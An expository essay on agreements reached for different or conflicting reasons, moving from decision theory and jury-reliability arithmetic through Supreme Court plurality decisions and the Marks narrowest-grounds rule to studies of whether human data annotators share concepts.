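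Suppose each man values winning at 1, calling off the duel at 0 and losing at −5, and each puts his own chance of winning at 0.85. Each then expects 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1, which is slightly better than no duel. But they can't both have a chance of 0.85, since one of them must lose. If they are evenly matched, each should expect 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 5 = −2. With these payoffs, the duel is worthwhile for a man only if his chance of winning is better than five in six, so it can't be worthwhile for both.

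Mongin used the term "spurious unanimity" for agreement that rests on offsetting disagreements. Two people who want opposite outcomes can both say yes to the same choice because each believes the outcome they want is the likely one.

The same thing can happen on a commission when two members vote to build a boardwalk through a marsh. One wants more visitors and expects the boardwalk to attract them, while the other wants fewer and expects it to spoil the place and keep them away. Whether visitor numbers rise or fall, one of the two members will regret the vote.

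The duel is a problem for the Pareto condition, a principle many economists take for granted, which says that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too. Earlier work had shown that this condition clashes with any consistent way of combining people's beliefs and values. Gilboa and colleagues conclude that the condition is too strong, and would apply it only to choices in which people's relevant beliefs are identical. Society can then average people's beliefs and, separately, their values. In the duel, the average belief gives each man an even chance of winning. Whoever wins, one man gets 1 and the other −5, an average of −2, so society should prefer that they not duel.

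Some people think unanimity should count even when the reasons conflict. If two adults want to bet $20 on a football match, it's their money, and a planner who stops them because one of them must be wrong isn't obviously helping them. This is a good reason to leave people alone, but it doesn't show that they have chosen well. The reason is also weaker when a vote affects people who don't vote, as a commission's decision usually does.

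Another reply is that a great deal of ordinary trade involves conflicting beliefs. A retired teacher sells some shares partly because she needs the cash and partly because she expects the price to fall, while the buyer expects it to rise. It would be strange if their agreement counted for nothing. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, offer a test that many such trades would pass. They argue that beliefs, unlike tastes, can be wrong, and that unanimity should count if there is some belief that everyone could share and that would still justify each person's choice. The duel fails this test, but the share sale may well pass, because if both expected a steady price, the teacher would still need cash and the buyer might still want somewhere to put his savings.

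By this test, the commissioners' reasons for the boardwalk conflicted, while their reasons for protecting the marsh's rare plant were different but compatible. No shared belief about visitors would justify both votes for the boardwalk. But if all the commissioners had believed that the plant was natural, held the bank together and might yield a drug, each would still have voted to protect it.

A harder reply is that somebody has to decide whose beliefs conflict and what follows from the conflict, and that person may know less than the people who agreed. Requiring identical beliefs doesn't solve this problem. As *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out, people can share a belief and still prefer something they would all reject if they pooled what they know.

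Suppose two engineers initially think a bridge has a one-in-fifty chance of failing, and each then privately finds a different crack that multiplies the odds of failure by five. Each now puts the risk at about 9 percent. They would close the bridge at 20 percent, so they agree to keep it open. If they had compared notes, and the cracks were independent evidence, they would have put the risk at about 34 percent. The 2024 paper adds that a planner who knew enough about people's beliefs to apply the restricted condition would already know enough to pool their information.

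### Why different reasons can strengthen a verdict

The engineers went wrong because they didn't combine two separate pieces of evidence. Separate pieces of evidence that agree can be very convincing together. In the early twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin won over most of the remaining skeptics about atoms by showing that about a dozen ways of counting molecules, from the jiggling of particles in water to the blue of the sky, gave roughly the same number.

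The same argument applies to verdicts. Suppose that, before anyone votes, protecting the marsh plant is as likely to be right as wrong, and that each commissioner is right about such questions 70 percent of the time, whichever answer is correct. One vote for protection makes the odds 7 to 3. Each further independent vote multiplies the odds by 7/3, so three votes make them 343 to 27, and the verdict is about 93 percent likely to be right. But if all three commissioners just adopted the conclusion of one botanist's report, their votes count as no more than one, and the verdict is still only 70 percent likely to be right.

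The 93 percent figure assumes that the commissioners' errors are independent, meaning that, whatever the right answer is, one commissioner's mistake does not make another's more likely. If there is one chance in five that they all relied on the same report, a unanimous verdict is only about 84 percent likely to be right, and if the chance is one in two, about 76 percent. The figure drops this much because people who copy the same source always agree, whereas three independent commissioners of this quality would be unanimous only 37 percent of the time. If a panel is nearly always unanimous, its members are therefore either much more than 70 percent reliable or not very independent.

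Different reasons are some evidence that people judged independently, but they don't guarantee it. Three commissioners who all dislike the developer may each come up with a different respectable argument about plants. The justices who approved Carrie Buck's sterilization had varied politics, but educated people in their society had heard much the same things about heredity. Even people who give the same reason may have checked it separately, like two ecologists who survey the roots in different years.

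The calculation also assumes that the commissioners' question has a right answer. Someone who thinks protecting plants is simply a matter of preference will take their agreement to show only that three people want the same thing.

Conflicting reasons need more care than reasons that merely differ. None of Perrin's ways of counting molecules implied that the others were faulty, but Jackson and Rutledge each thought the other's argument was mistaken. Someone who knows only the vote, and treats the justices as independent judges who are each right 70 percent of the time, would cancel four votes on each side. That leaves one vote for the statute and a 70 percent chance that it is valid.

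The second reads the opinions and applies the same method to each argument, again starting from even odds. Given the six-to-three vote, the Article I argument has about a 7 percent chance of being sound. Given the seven-to-two vote, the Article III argument has about a 1 percent chance. If the two questions are independent, the chance that at least one argument is sound, and so that the statute is valid, is only about 9 percent.

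These aren't serious estimates, since justices read the same precedents and talk to each other. But the second reader has used more of the evidence, and it supports the opposite conclusion. The first reader's best defense is that people may judge cases more reliably than they explain them, as Jonsen and Toulmin believed about the National Commission. If so, the votes on the result could deserve more weight than the votes on the arguments. That's plausible when the question is whether an experiment on a child is cruel, but much less so when it is whether a Washington insurance company may sue in Maryland, because hardly anyone has a reliable instinct about that.

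Even when different reasons make a verdict more credible, it can be a poor guide to the next case. A developer who learns that the commissioners had three independent reasons for saving the plant can be fairly confident that they were right about the plant. But he can't tell from this how they will vote on the snail, which only the preservationist cares about. If all three had been preservationists relying on the same botanist, he would have had less reason to trust their verdict on the plant, but he could have predicted their vote on the snail.

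A week after *Tidewater*, the U.S. Supreme Court told a lower court to reconsider another suit involving the same statute in light of the decision, so the verdict was already useful. But the statute also opened the federal courts to citizens of Hawaii and Alaska, which were then territories. Jackson had relied on a clause about governing the District, and Rutledge on the injustice of excluding the District's citizens. Lawyers disagree about what later courts must follow in such a decision, and a lawyer in Honolulu in 1949 would have had to guess whether either argument covered her client, and whether it mattered that a majority of the Court had rejected each one.

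## How later courts read a decision that has no agreed reason

*Tidewater* gave the Honolulu lawyer a result but no reason that most of the justices accepted. A later court can learn very little from a result alone, because the next plaintiff will differ in many ways from the winner, an insurance company from Washington, D.C., with a contract dispute in Maryland. The court needs a reason to know which differences matter. If the company won because Congress governs the District, it matters where a plaintiff comes from but not what it sells.

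Ryan Williams, in *Questioning Marks* (2017), distinguishes two duties that lower courts owe to a Supreme Court decision. They must reach results that they can reconcile with the earlier judgment, meaning who won, who lost and what the winner got, and they must follow the rule or rationale behind it, called the *ratio decidendi*. Usually one majority opinion supplies both the judgment and the rationale. In a plurality decision, a majority supports the result but no single rationale has a majority, so a lower court can know who won without knowing what rule to apply. Williams calls these decisions a special kind of incompletely theorized agreement.

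Plurality decisions are rare. They made up 3.4 percent of the Supreme Court's decisions between 1953 and 2006, according to a count Williams cites in *Plurality Decisions and the Ambiguity of Precedential Authority* (2022). But they often come in the disputes that most divide the public, such as those over abortion, guns, voting rights and the death penalty.

### The narrowest grounds

The Supreme Court's one general instruction on plurality decisions comes from *Marks v. United States* (1977). Stanley Marks and others had distributed sexually explicit material. Before their trial, the Court made obscenity easier to prove, and the trial judge used the new test. The defendants wanted the older test from *Memoirs v. Massachusetts* (1966), but no opinion in *Memoirs* had won five votes. The Court ruled that when no single rationale has the support of five justices, the decision's holding is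 the position of those who concurred "on the narrowest grounds".

*Memoirs* concerned *Fanny Hill*, an eighteenth-century erotic novel that Massachusetts courts had declared obscene. Six justices reversed, for three reasons. William Brennan, Earl Warren and Abe Fortas thought a state could suppress a book only if, among other things, it was "utterly without redeeming social value". Potter Stewart would have let states ban only hard-core pornography. Hugo Black and William Douglas thought states could not ban obscenity at all under the First Amendment.

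Suppose three works meet all of Brennan's other conditions for obscenity. The six justices would have treated them as follows:

| Work | Brennan, Warren, Fortas | Stewart | Black, Douglas |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novel with some literary value, not hard-core | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| A worthless magazine, not hard-core | Not protected | Protected | Protected |
| A worthless hard-core film | Not protected | Not protected | Protected |

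Brennan's ground is the narrowest because it protects the least. Black and Douglas would protect everything it protects, and together with Brennan's group they make five votes even without Stewart. So the Court held in *Marks* that Brennan's test had been the law, and that the defendants should have had the benefit of it.

Richard Re (2018) objects in *Brief of Professor Richard M. Re as Amicus Curiae* that Black and Douglas never accepted Brennan's test. They may have opposed obscenity prosecutions because they didn't want judges deciding which books have social value. Re imagines four justices who oppose all prosecutions for political protest and a fifth who opposes them unless the protesters are communists. Opposing all the prosecutions doesn't commit the four to a rule that protects everyone except communists, and they might think such a rule worse than none.

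The five justices share no reason, as Re says, but they would all free a protester who isn't a communist. Brennan, Black and their colleagues would likewise all have protected a novel with some literary value. Most of the disagreement about *Marks* is over whether agreement on the outcomes of a whole class of cases, without a shared reason, is enough to make law.

For a while the Court gave even less reasoning in obscenity cases. From 1967 it reversed about thirty convictions in brief unsigned orders, whenever at least five justices, each applying their own test, thought the material was protected. Publishers couldn't tell from these orders what else they could legally print.

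### When no ground is narrowest

*Freeman v. United States* (2011) was about prisoners who had pleaded guilty in exchange for a particular sentence. A federal statute lets a judge shorten a sentence "based on" a guideline range that the Sentencing Commission has since lowered. Freeman's range had come down because the Commission reduced its penalties for crack cocaine. Five justices agreed that he could ask for a shorter sentence.

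Anthony Kennedy, writing for four of them, thought a prisoner was eligible if the range had played a part in the judge's decision to accept the deal. Sonia Sotomayor thought that the deal itself had to use the range. The four dissenters thought that a sentence of this kind was based on the deal and never on the guidelines. The positions produce these results:

| Did the deal use the range? | Did the judge rely on it? | Kennedy (4 votes) | Sotomayor (1) | Dissent (4) | Votes for eligibility |
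|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Eligible | Eligible | Not eligible | 5 |
| No | Yes | Eligible | Not eligible | Not eligible | 4 |
| Yes | No | Not eligible | Eligible | Not eligible | 1 |
| No | No | Not eligible | Not eligible | Not eligible | 0 |

The third row is unusual but possible, since a judge might decide that the deal used the wrong range and accept it anyway for other reasons. Lower courts disagreed about whether Kennedy's test excludes that prisoner. If it does, each test covers some prisoners the other doesn't, so neither is the narrowest.

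Steinman (2018), in *Nonmajority Opinions and Biconditional Rules*, shows that a problem would remain even without the third row. Charlie wants to go out to lunch only on Fridays, and his colleague Pam on Thursdays and Fridays. Charlie's rule is narrower about going out, because Pam would also go out on any day he would. But it is broader about staying in, because he would stay in four days a week and she would stay in three. They agree about Friday and about Monday to Wednesday. If they treated Charlie's rule as the narrowest and followed it every day, they would stay in on Thursday, which Pam never agreed to.

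Most federal appeals courts treated Sotomayor's opinion in *Freeman* as the narrowest because it seemed to make fewer prisoners eligible for a sentence reduction, and then used it to rule prisoners ineligible. But an opinion that makes fewer prisoners eligible also excludes more of them, so hers was the broader opinion on who is ineligible.

In *Rapanos v. United States* (2006), the rationales overlapped, but neither contained the other. The Court was deciding which wetlands the federal government may protect under the Clean Water Act. Antonin Scalia, writing for four justices, would have covered only wetlands with a continuous surface connection to a relatively permanent body of water. Kennedy, this time writing only for himself, would have covered wetlands with a significant effect on navigable waters. The marsh commission's developer could face a case where only one of the tests applies.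 If the marsh drains into a small permanent stream but makes no difference to the river downstream, Scalia's test covers it and Kennedy's doesn't. If a bank of earth cuts the marsh off from the river, but the marsh soaks up floods that would otherwise reach the river, only Kennedy's test covers it.

Some appeals courts followed Kennedy's test alone. Others followed the four dissenters' suggestion that the government should have authority over wetlands that pass either test. The confusion lasted until 2023, when five justices in *Sackett v. EPA* adopted something close to Scalia's test.

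### Five methods

Erik Hughes was a prisoner in the second row of the *Freeman* table. His deal didn't mention a guideline range, but the judge had considered one before accepting it. Five methods of reading *Freeman* would have treated his request for a shorter sentence like this:

| Method | Opinions it uses | Procedure | Hughes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical subset | Those supporting the result | See whether one rationale's cases all fall inside the others'. If so, follow it. If not, only the result binds. | Open |
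| Fifth vote | Mainly those supporting the result | Find the opinion of the justice whose vote was decisive, and follow all of it. | Loses |
| Issue by issue | All, including dissents | Divide the case into legal questions, and follow any answer with five votes. | Loses |
| Shared agreement | Those whose votes the result needed | Follow the decision wherever all their rationales give the same answer. | Open |
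| Majority rationale only | All | See whether five justices expressly supported one rule. If not, there is no precedent. | Open |

The appeals courts in Washington, D.C., and on the West Coast used the logical-subset method and found that no opinion in *Freeman* controlled. That left them free to choose among the opinions, and they followed Kennedy's. The method gives a clear answer when the rationales are nested, as in *Memoirs*, but otherwise only the result binds later courts.

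Under the fifth-vote method, later courts always have a full opinion to follow, even if only one justice wrote it. The appeals court in Atlanta used a version of this method and ruled against Hughes.

Issue-by-issue voting also counts the dissenters' votes. Sotomayor and the four dissenters all thought that a sentence like Hughes's is based on the plea deal rather than the judge's own calculations, so there are five votes against him. But the majorities on separate issues can contradict the judgment, as they did in *Tidewater*.

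Under Williams's shared-agreement rule, *Freeman* requires later courts to find a prisoner eligible when both Kennedy's and Sotomayor's rationales make the prisoner eligible, as in the first row of the table. Steinman points out that the two opinions also agree on cases where neither rationale does, so the same approach makes prisoners in the last row ineligible. *Freeman* does not bind later courts when only one rationale makes the prisoner eligible.

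With more rationales, the binding set is *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂ ∩ … ∩ *R*ₙ, where each *R* is the set of cases in which one of the rationales needed for the result would produce that result again. The result in *Memoirs* needed the votes of Brennan's group and of Black and Douglas, but not Stewart's. Brennan's set contains works with some social value, and Black and Douglas's contains all works, so the intersection is Brennan's set. Williams's rule therefore agrees with *Marks* about *Memoirs*. It also works for *Rapanos*, where the tests merely overlap. The marsh is protected if it passes both tests and unprotected if it fails both, and a lower court must decide for itself if the marsh passes only one.

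Re would treat a decision as precedent only if five justices expressly supported one rule. Otherwise, the decision would bind only the parties to the case. The five justices would not need to share a theory behind the rule. In *McDonald v. City of Chicago* (2010), five justices agreed that states must respect the right to keep and bear arms, but Clarence Thomas relied on a different clause of the Fourteenth Amendment from the other four. Re counts that agreement as precedent.

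Re's position is harder to apply than it first seems, because judges who disagree on one rule may agree on a less ambitious one. The five justices in the *Freeman* majority all rejected the dissenters' view that prisoners with such deals are never eligible. Re could reasonably reply that they should have written this down together if they wanted it to bind anyone, but their not doing so doesn't show that they disagreed.

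### Guidance, discretion and outliers

An obvious objection to the shared-agreement rule is that it doesn't guide lower courts when they most need help. Few people will litigate cases in the first row of the *Freeman* table, where the answer is clear, so most disputes that reach court will fall in the second and third rows, where Williams's rule leaves the judge to decide.

Williams replies that this discretion comes from the Supreme Court's own failure to agree, and that lower courts can keep working through the question as they did before. A plurality decision also rules out some arguments. After *Freeman*, no lower court could adopt the dissenters' view, since Freeman would have lost under it. That constraint is modest, and it doesn't help a judge choose between Kennedy's and Sotomayor's opinions.

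Discretion also means that the rules differ from place to place. A prisoner sentenced in Georgia could lose a request that one sentenced in California would win, although the same federal statute applied to both. In Hughes's case, the government argued that the logical-subset method would prevent the Supreme Court from creating national uniformity when the justices agree on a result for different reasons.

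The rival methods have not produced uniformity, which weakens that argument. Appeals courts had already read *United States v. Santos*, a 2008 plurality decision about money laundering, in four different ways when another court rejected all four readings and added a fifth. Courts that agree they must find the narrowest grounds can still disagree about which grounds those are.

The fifth-vote method creates a different problem because it can turn one justice's view into national law. The plurality and the dissent in *Freeman*, eight justices in all, rejected Sotomayor's test and sharply criticized it, yet most appeals courts applied it. *Beyond the Marks Rule* (Re, 2019) argues that the method also discourages compromise, because a justice who writes alone on narrow grounds may make the law without persuading anyone.

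Defenders can answer that the decisive justice is a good guide to how the Court would vote. The table partly supports them. In the first, second and last rows, at least five justices would reach Sotomayor's result, though most reject her reasons. But in the third row she would lose by eight to one. The prediction works only if her position lies between the others on every kind of case, and the lower courts couldn't agree on whether it does.

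Justice Samuel Alito raised a related doubt when the Court heard Hughes's case, according to the Congressional Research Service's *What Happens When Five Supreme Court Justices Can't Agree?* (2018). Suppose four friends want to see a romantic comedy, two want a romantic comedy in French, and four want a mystery. French romantic comedies are a subset of romantic comedies, but it would be odd to say that the group has therefore chosen the French film, because the four who asked for any romantic comedy might hate subtitles.

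Re's alternative leaves it to the justices, whom he calls the "cheapest precedent creators", to agree on a rule. Nine justices in one building can find out whether they agree far more easily than hundreds of judges can work it out from their opinions years later. The drawback is that a trial judge could refuse to consider a prisoner in the first row of the table, even though five justices had just said that an identical prisoner was eligible. Re expects that lower courts would give the opinions respectful attention, and few judges would want to ignore such a prediction, but they would not have to follow it.

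Williams traces these disputes to three ideas of what precedent is. The first is that a precedent binds because of the reasons that explain its judgment, which supports his shared-agreement rule. The second is that a lower court's job is to predict what the higher court will do, so it should count dissenters too. The third is that precedent consists of whatever rules a majority of the justices announce, which could support either issue-by-issue voting or Re's position. The three ideas usually lead to the same result when there is a majority opinion. Williams doubts that the logical-subset and fifth-vote methods fit any of them.

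Prediction is the weakest of the three ideas for plurality decisions, because the votes are close, the Supreme Court may not return to the subject for years, and one retirement can reverse the answer. Choosing between the shared-agreement rule and Re's rule is harder. The shared-agreement rule seems better for people who have to obey the law in the meantime, since it preserves the existing agreement without inventing more. But under Re's rule, the justices can't leave a lower court to find an agreement they never noticed themselves.

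### The Supreme Court declines to choose

Hughes's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to explain how *Marks* works. The Court received extensive arguments on the question but decided in June 2018 that it didn't need to answer it. Six justices agreed on an interpretation of the sentencing statute close to Kennedy's, and Hughes won. Sotomayor still thought her own reading was better, but she joined the majority because *Freeman* had left the law in confusion. She thereby gave up the position that some lower courts had followed as the best guide to the Supreme Court.

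Two years later the Supreme Court had to interpret one of its own plurality decisions. *Apodaca v. Oregon* (1972) had allowed states to convict people of serious crimes without a unanimous jury. Four justices thought the Constitution didn't require unanimity in any court, and the four dissenters thought it required unanimity in every court. Lewis Powell agreed with the dissenters about federal trials, but he thought the right applied less strictly to the states, and his vote decided the case. Oregon won even though five justices believed that the Sixth Amendment requires unanimity and eight believed that it means the same thing in state and federal courts.

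Powell and the four justices who voted with him had incompatible reasons, so neither rationale was a subset of the other. But both allowed a state to accept a ten-to-two verdict. Under the shared-agreement rule, *Apodaca* was therefore binding precedent for state trials and left the question open for federal trials. Under Re's rule, it bound only the parties.

In *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), the Supreme Court heard the appeal of a man serving life without parole for murder after a jury convicted him by ten votes to two. Six justices decided that states, like the federal government, need unanimous juries to convict. Neil Gorsuch, joined by Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Stephen Breyer, argued that *Apodaca* had never been a precedent, because following it would let one justice bind the Court to a theory that the others had rejected. Sotomayor and Brett Kavanaugh treated it as a precedent and voted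 to overrule it. Thomas also voted to require unanimity, but relied on his own view of the Fourteenth Amendment. Alito, in a dissent joined by John Roberts and Elena Kagan, thought *Apodaca*'s result was binding even without an agreed reason.

Kavanaugh counted six justices who treated *Apodaca*'s result as a precedent and a different six who thought the Court should overrule it. No theory of how to read plurality decisions had majority support, so *Ramos* gave lower courts no new guidance on *Marks*.

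### *Furman*: five reasons for one paragraph

The narrowest-grounds rule was first used on *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), in which the majority shared hardly any reasoning. Five justices set aside the death sentences of three men. In a one-paragraph unsigned opinion, the Court declared the sentences cruel and unusual but didn't explain why. Each of the five wrote separately, and none joined another's opinion. Each of the four dissenters also wrote an opinion.

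Brennan and Thurgood Marshall thought the death penalty was always unconstitutional. Douglas objected that juries with unlimited discretion could use it against poor people and minorities. Stewart compared a death sentence to a lightning strike, because it fell on only a few of the people who committed the same crimes, for no apparent reason. Byron White thought states executed people too rarely to deter anyone.

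The paragraph on its own was close to full particularity, like a jury's "guilty". But the justices, unlike jurors, published their reasons at great length, so readers had to work out which of the many reasons counted.

About 35 states wrote new death penalty laws in the four years after *Furman*, and they made different guesses about what it required. Some concluded that juries had too much discretion and gave them standards to follow. Others removed the discretion by making death mandatory for certain murders. By the shared-agreement rule, *Furman* didn't settle whether either kind of law was valid, because all five rationales condemned a system in which juries chose freely and rarely chose death, but only Brennan's and Marshall's clearly condemned every alternative.

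In *Gregg v. Georgia* (1976), Stewart, Powell and John Paul Stevens took the holding of *Furman* from the opinions of Stewart and White, because those two had concurred on the narrowest grounds. They took those opinions to mean that a state must guide and limit a jury's discretion. Georgia's new law did so by requiring a separate sentencing hearing, at least one aggravating fact from a list, and review by the state's highest court. Seven justices upheld it. On the same day, five justices struck down North Carolina's mandatory death penalty.

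*Furman* supported only part of what *Gregg* decided. Five justices in *Furman* had agreed that death sentences imposed under unguided discretion were invalid, but not that guided discretion would make them valid. Brennan and Marshall dissented in *Gregg* because they thought nothing could. Agreeing on why a law is invalid doesn't settle what would fix it, so the justices had to decide that in 1976.

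Only three justices supported the footnote that stated the narrowest-grounds rule, and as Re points out, it cited no relevant authority. A year later, the majority in *Marks* quoted the footnote without defending it.

### The tariff case: one shared reason, one disputed doctrine

Supreme Court justices can avoid much of this trouble by joining only the parts of an opinion they accept. They did so in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. Soon after he took office in 2025, Donald Trump used the act to put tariffs on imports from nearly every country. Six justices held that the act doesn't authorize tariffs.

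All six justices in the majority joined a section of Roberts's opinion about the words of the statute. The statute lists nine things that a president may do, such as investigate, block and prohibit, and mentions neither tariffs nor duties. A tariff is a tax, and Congress uses other words when it delegates the power to tax. The government couldn't name any other statute in which a power to "regulate" includes a power to tax. Kagan pointed out in a separate opinion that the nine verbs apply to eleven kinds of transaction, which makes 99 possible actions. Apart from regulating imports, which was the action in dispute, none of them raises revenue.

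Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive must point to clear authorization from Congress when it claims an extraordinary power of great economic and political importance. Only Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined that part of his opinion. Kagan, Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought the doctrine unnecessary because the government lost on an ordinary reading of the statute. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito dissented.

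This is the kind of agreement that Sunstein recommended to courts. Six justices who disagree about how to read statutes accepted a low-level principle, that a power to regulate imports under this act doesn't include a power to tax them. *Marks* has no work to do, because the principle has a majority, and Re's stricter rule accepts it too. Some later disputes are now easy and others are not:

| Later dispute | What the six justices' shared reasoning does |
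|---|---|
| A 2 percent tariff on one product for one month, under the same act | Settles it: the president may not impose it |
| A ban or quota on imports, under the same act | Leaves the exact limits open, but treats blocking imports as an ordinary use of the act |
| A fee for an import license, under the same act | Counts against a fee meant to raise revenue; says little about one that only covers costs |
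| A tariff under a different act | Leaves it open, since the answer depends on that act's wording and conditions |
| An agency's claim that "regulate" in some other law lets it tax | Doesn't decide it, but gives strong reasons to reject it |
| Whether a president needs clear authorization for other major actions in foreign affairs | Leaves it open |

The first row shows that a shallow reason can be wide. The appeals court had ruled against Trump's tariffs because they were unlimited in scope, amount and duration, which might have left room for smaller ones. The major questions doctrine might have too, since a brief tariff on one product is hardly a major question. Under the plainer argument about the act's words, a tariff is a tax and the act doesn't authorize taxes, so it rules out tariffs of any size.

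The last row is much less settled. Roberts denied that the major questions doctrine has a general exception for emergencies and saw little sense in a foreign affairs exception for tariffs, but he spoke for only three justices. The dissenters wanted a foreign affairs exception, and Kagan's group saw no need for the doctrine at all. The doctrine survives, because six justices had endorsed it in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), but it is uncertain how far it applies to foreign affairs.

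Even the three who relied on the doctrine disagreed about what it is. Gorsuch treats it as a rule that Congress must speak clearly before it gives away a major power. Barrett treats it as part of finding the most natural meaning of a statute in context, and less obvious clues from Congress may be enough. If the most natural reading of a future statute gave the president a major power without quite spelling it out, Barrett would let him use it and Gorsuch apparently wouldn't.

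Gorsuch also suspected that Kagan was applying the doctrine under another name. She had asked whether any president had claimed this power before and whether Congress would have been likely to grant it, and judges ask much the same questions under the doctrine. Kagan answered that she almost regretted to tell him she was not a convert. Earlier cases support her. She thought an ordinary reading favored the government when the Biden administration used broadly worded statutes to cancel $430 billion of student debt, and when the Environmental Protection Agency claimed the power to shift the country away from coal. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett voted against the government in both cases. The agreement among the six justices in the tariff case is therefore poor evidence that they share an idea of how much power Congress gives to presidents.

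The disagreement may matter next in three kinds of case, according to an essay by Harvard law professor Kristen Eichensehr: challenges to international agreements and the laws that carry them out, disputes over whether federal foreign policy overrides state law, and lawsuits over a president's power to settle Americans' claims against other countries. The essay's abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Eichensehr on the Major Questions Doctrine, Exceptions, and Foreign Affairs* (2026).

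The last of these shows how little a lower court could take from the tariff case. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Court let the president suspend claims against Iran as part of the deal that ended the hostage crisis. The government cited that decision to defend the tariffs, but all six justices agreed that it was exceedingly narrow and had nothing to do with tariffs. A judge reviewing a new settlement of claims would therefore know to read *Dames & Moore* narrowly. But only three of the six would have her require the president to show clear authorization, while the other three would have her simply read the statute.

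## How often people who give the same label share a concept

The justices in the tariff case published their reasons, so a later judge can see where the six would disagree. People who label examples for an AI system usually record only the labels. If three of them mark the same hundred messages as harassment, they may share a concept, or they may have three different concepts that all cover those messages.

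The marsh commissioners' first vote settled little because many different concepts were consistent with it. Suppose only three facts about an organism matter to anyone: whether it is natural, whether it supports an ecosystem, and whether it might yield a drug. That makes eight kinds of organism. A concept of what deserves protection has to give a yes or a no for each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible concepts. A unanimous vote to protect the marsh plant rules out half of them, and more votes on plants of the same kind rule out none. The commissioners' differences emerged only when they considered the snail and the reed.

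New cases like these are the most direct test of whether people share a concept, but researchers have to think of the rival concepts first. A researcher who never suspected that anyone cared about drugs wouldn't know which plants to ask about. People may also answer differently because they disagree about the facts, as the two ecologists did about whether sedges would hold the bank.

Researchers can also ask people to explain their labels, which may reveal a concept nobody had thought of. But explanations leave out whatever people can't put into words, don't bother to mention or would rather not admit.

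A third test, which doesn't require people to explain themselves, is to ask them which cases seem most alike. If the ecologist finds the marsh plant more like the reed and the preservationist finds it more like the snail, they are probably attending to different things. But any two things are alike in many ways, and the similarity a person notices when comparing them may not affect how that person labels them.

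### How many versions of "finch"?

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked 1,799 Americans questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Half compared animals and half compared politicians. Each participant had one target, such as "finch" or "Richard Nixon", and saw every pair that could be made from the other nine animals or politicians, 36 in all. They chose the member of each pair that was more like the target, and they went through all the pairs twice. With each choice, they also guessed how many people in a hundred would agree with them.

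People repeated their own answers 88 percent of the time, so they weren't choosing at random. They agreed with each other much less. (The reported average is 50 percent, with a range from 33 to 62 across words. That can't be simple agreement, because two random people must agree on a two-way choice at least about half the time.)

The researchers then sorted people into groups with a statistical model that favors having few groups but also favors groups whose members give the same answers, allowing for how often people contradicted themselves. With up to 100 people per word, this produced 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. The chance that two random people belonged to the same group was about 14 to 70 percent for the animals and 13 to 33 percent for the politicians.

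A sample will miss rare versions of a concept, so Marti and colleagues borrowed a method ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey missed from the number that turned up only once or twice. Suppose 90 people fall into ten groups, four with one member and two with two. The basic formula adds about 4² ÷ (2 × 2) = 4 unseen groups, for a total of 14. With a refined version, the researchers estimated that the population holds between 5 and 50 versions of the concept behind each word. They summarize this as at least ten to thirty for common nouns.

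People had little idea that others differed. When about 80 percent or fewer of the others agreed with them, they guessed that roughly two-thirds did, even when almost nobody else had given their answer.

A second experiment, with 1,000 people, replaced the comparisons with yes-or-no questions about 105 adjectives. Nearly everyone thought seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether they are graceful. The number of groups was similar, at 6 to 11 for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians.

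Many of these differences may not affect how people apply the word. One person may compare a penguin to a chicken because both are birds, and another may compare it to a whale because both swim, but at the zoo they would still call the same animals penguins. The experiments didn't test how people apply the words, so they don't show that people with different concepts of a finch would disagree about which birds are finches.

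The differences matter more when people extend a rule by analogy. If a law mentions chickens and whales but not penguins, these two people might well disagree about how it applies to penguins, and neither would expect the disagreement.

### The same label for different reasons

Much of the evidence on explanations comes from natural language inference, a standard task in AI research. People read two sentences and decide whether the first makes the second true ("entailment"), false ("contradiction") or neither ("neutral").

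Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023), in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, recruited 48 English speakers to label 122 pairs of sentences and explain their choices. The resulting dataset, LiveNLI, has 1,415 explanations, at least ten for each pair. In one pair, the speaker of the first sentence is sick of winter because everything looks dead, and the second sentence is "I'm so sick of summer." Two people labeled this pair a contradiction. One reasoned that the speaker was talking about winter, not summer, and the other that someone who hates winter for its dead plants probably loves summer.

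This is within-label variation: people give an item the same label but explain it differently. Jiang and colleagues found it in 16 of the 122 pairs (about 13 percent). People who agree in this way might label a new case differently. Suppose the second sentence had been "I'm so sick of airports." The first person might call that a contradiction too, since the speaker was talking about winter, not airports. The second would have no reason to, because hating winter has nothing to do with airports.

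*LiTEx* (2025) found much more variation. Researchers sorted explanations for 1,002 sentence pairs from an older dataset, three per pair, into eight kinds of reasoning. One kind points out that the first sentence doesn't mention something, and another relies on knowledge of how the world usually works. For 61 percent of the pairs, people had used more than one kind to support the same label. The figure was 78 percent for entailment and 48 percent for neutral.

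The gap between 13 and 61 percent comes at least partly from different counting rules. Jiang and colleagues counted only very different explanations, whereas *LiTEx* counted any difference in kind. Explanations that differ in kind can also be nearly the same in substance. For example, "Tall and short are not the same" counts as a point about word meanings, but the remark that no man can be both at once counts as a point about logic. The people who wrote the older explanations also hadn't chosen the labels. They were defending an answer they had been given, so their explanations are poor evidence of why anyone would choose it.

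Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, avoided that last problem by applying the same eight kinds to LiveNLI and to VariErr, a set of 500 pairs for which people also explained their own labels. They followed four annotators in each dataset and checked how often two explanations of the same item were of the same kind:

| How the four people labeled the item | Same kind of reason, VariErr | Same kind of reason, LiveNLI |
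|---|---|---|
| All four alike | 76% | 62% |
| Three against one | 60% | 56% |
| Two against two | 56% | 60% |
| Two alike, the other two each different | 50% | 54% |

In LiveNLI, unanimous agreement on a label is a very weak sign that people reasoned alike, because the figure falls only from 62 to 54 percent when the four people use all three labels between them.

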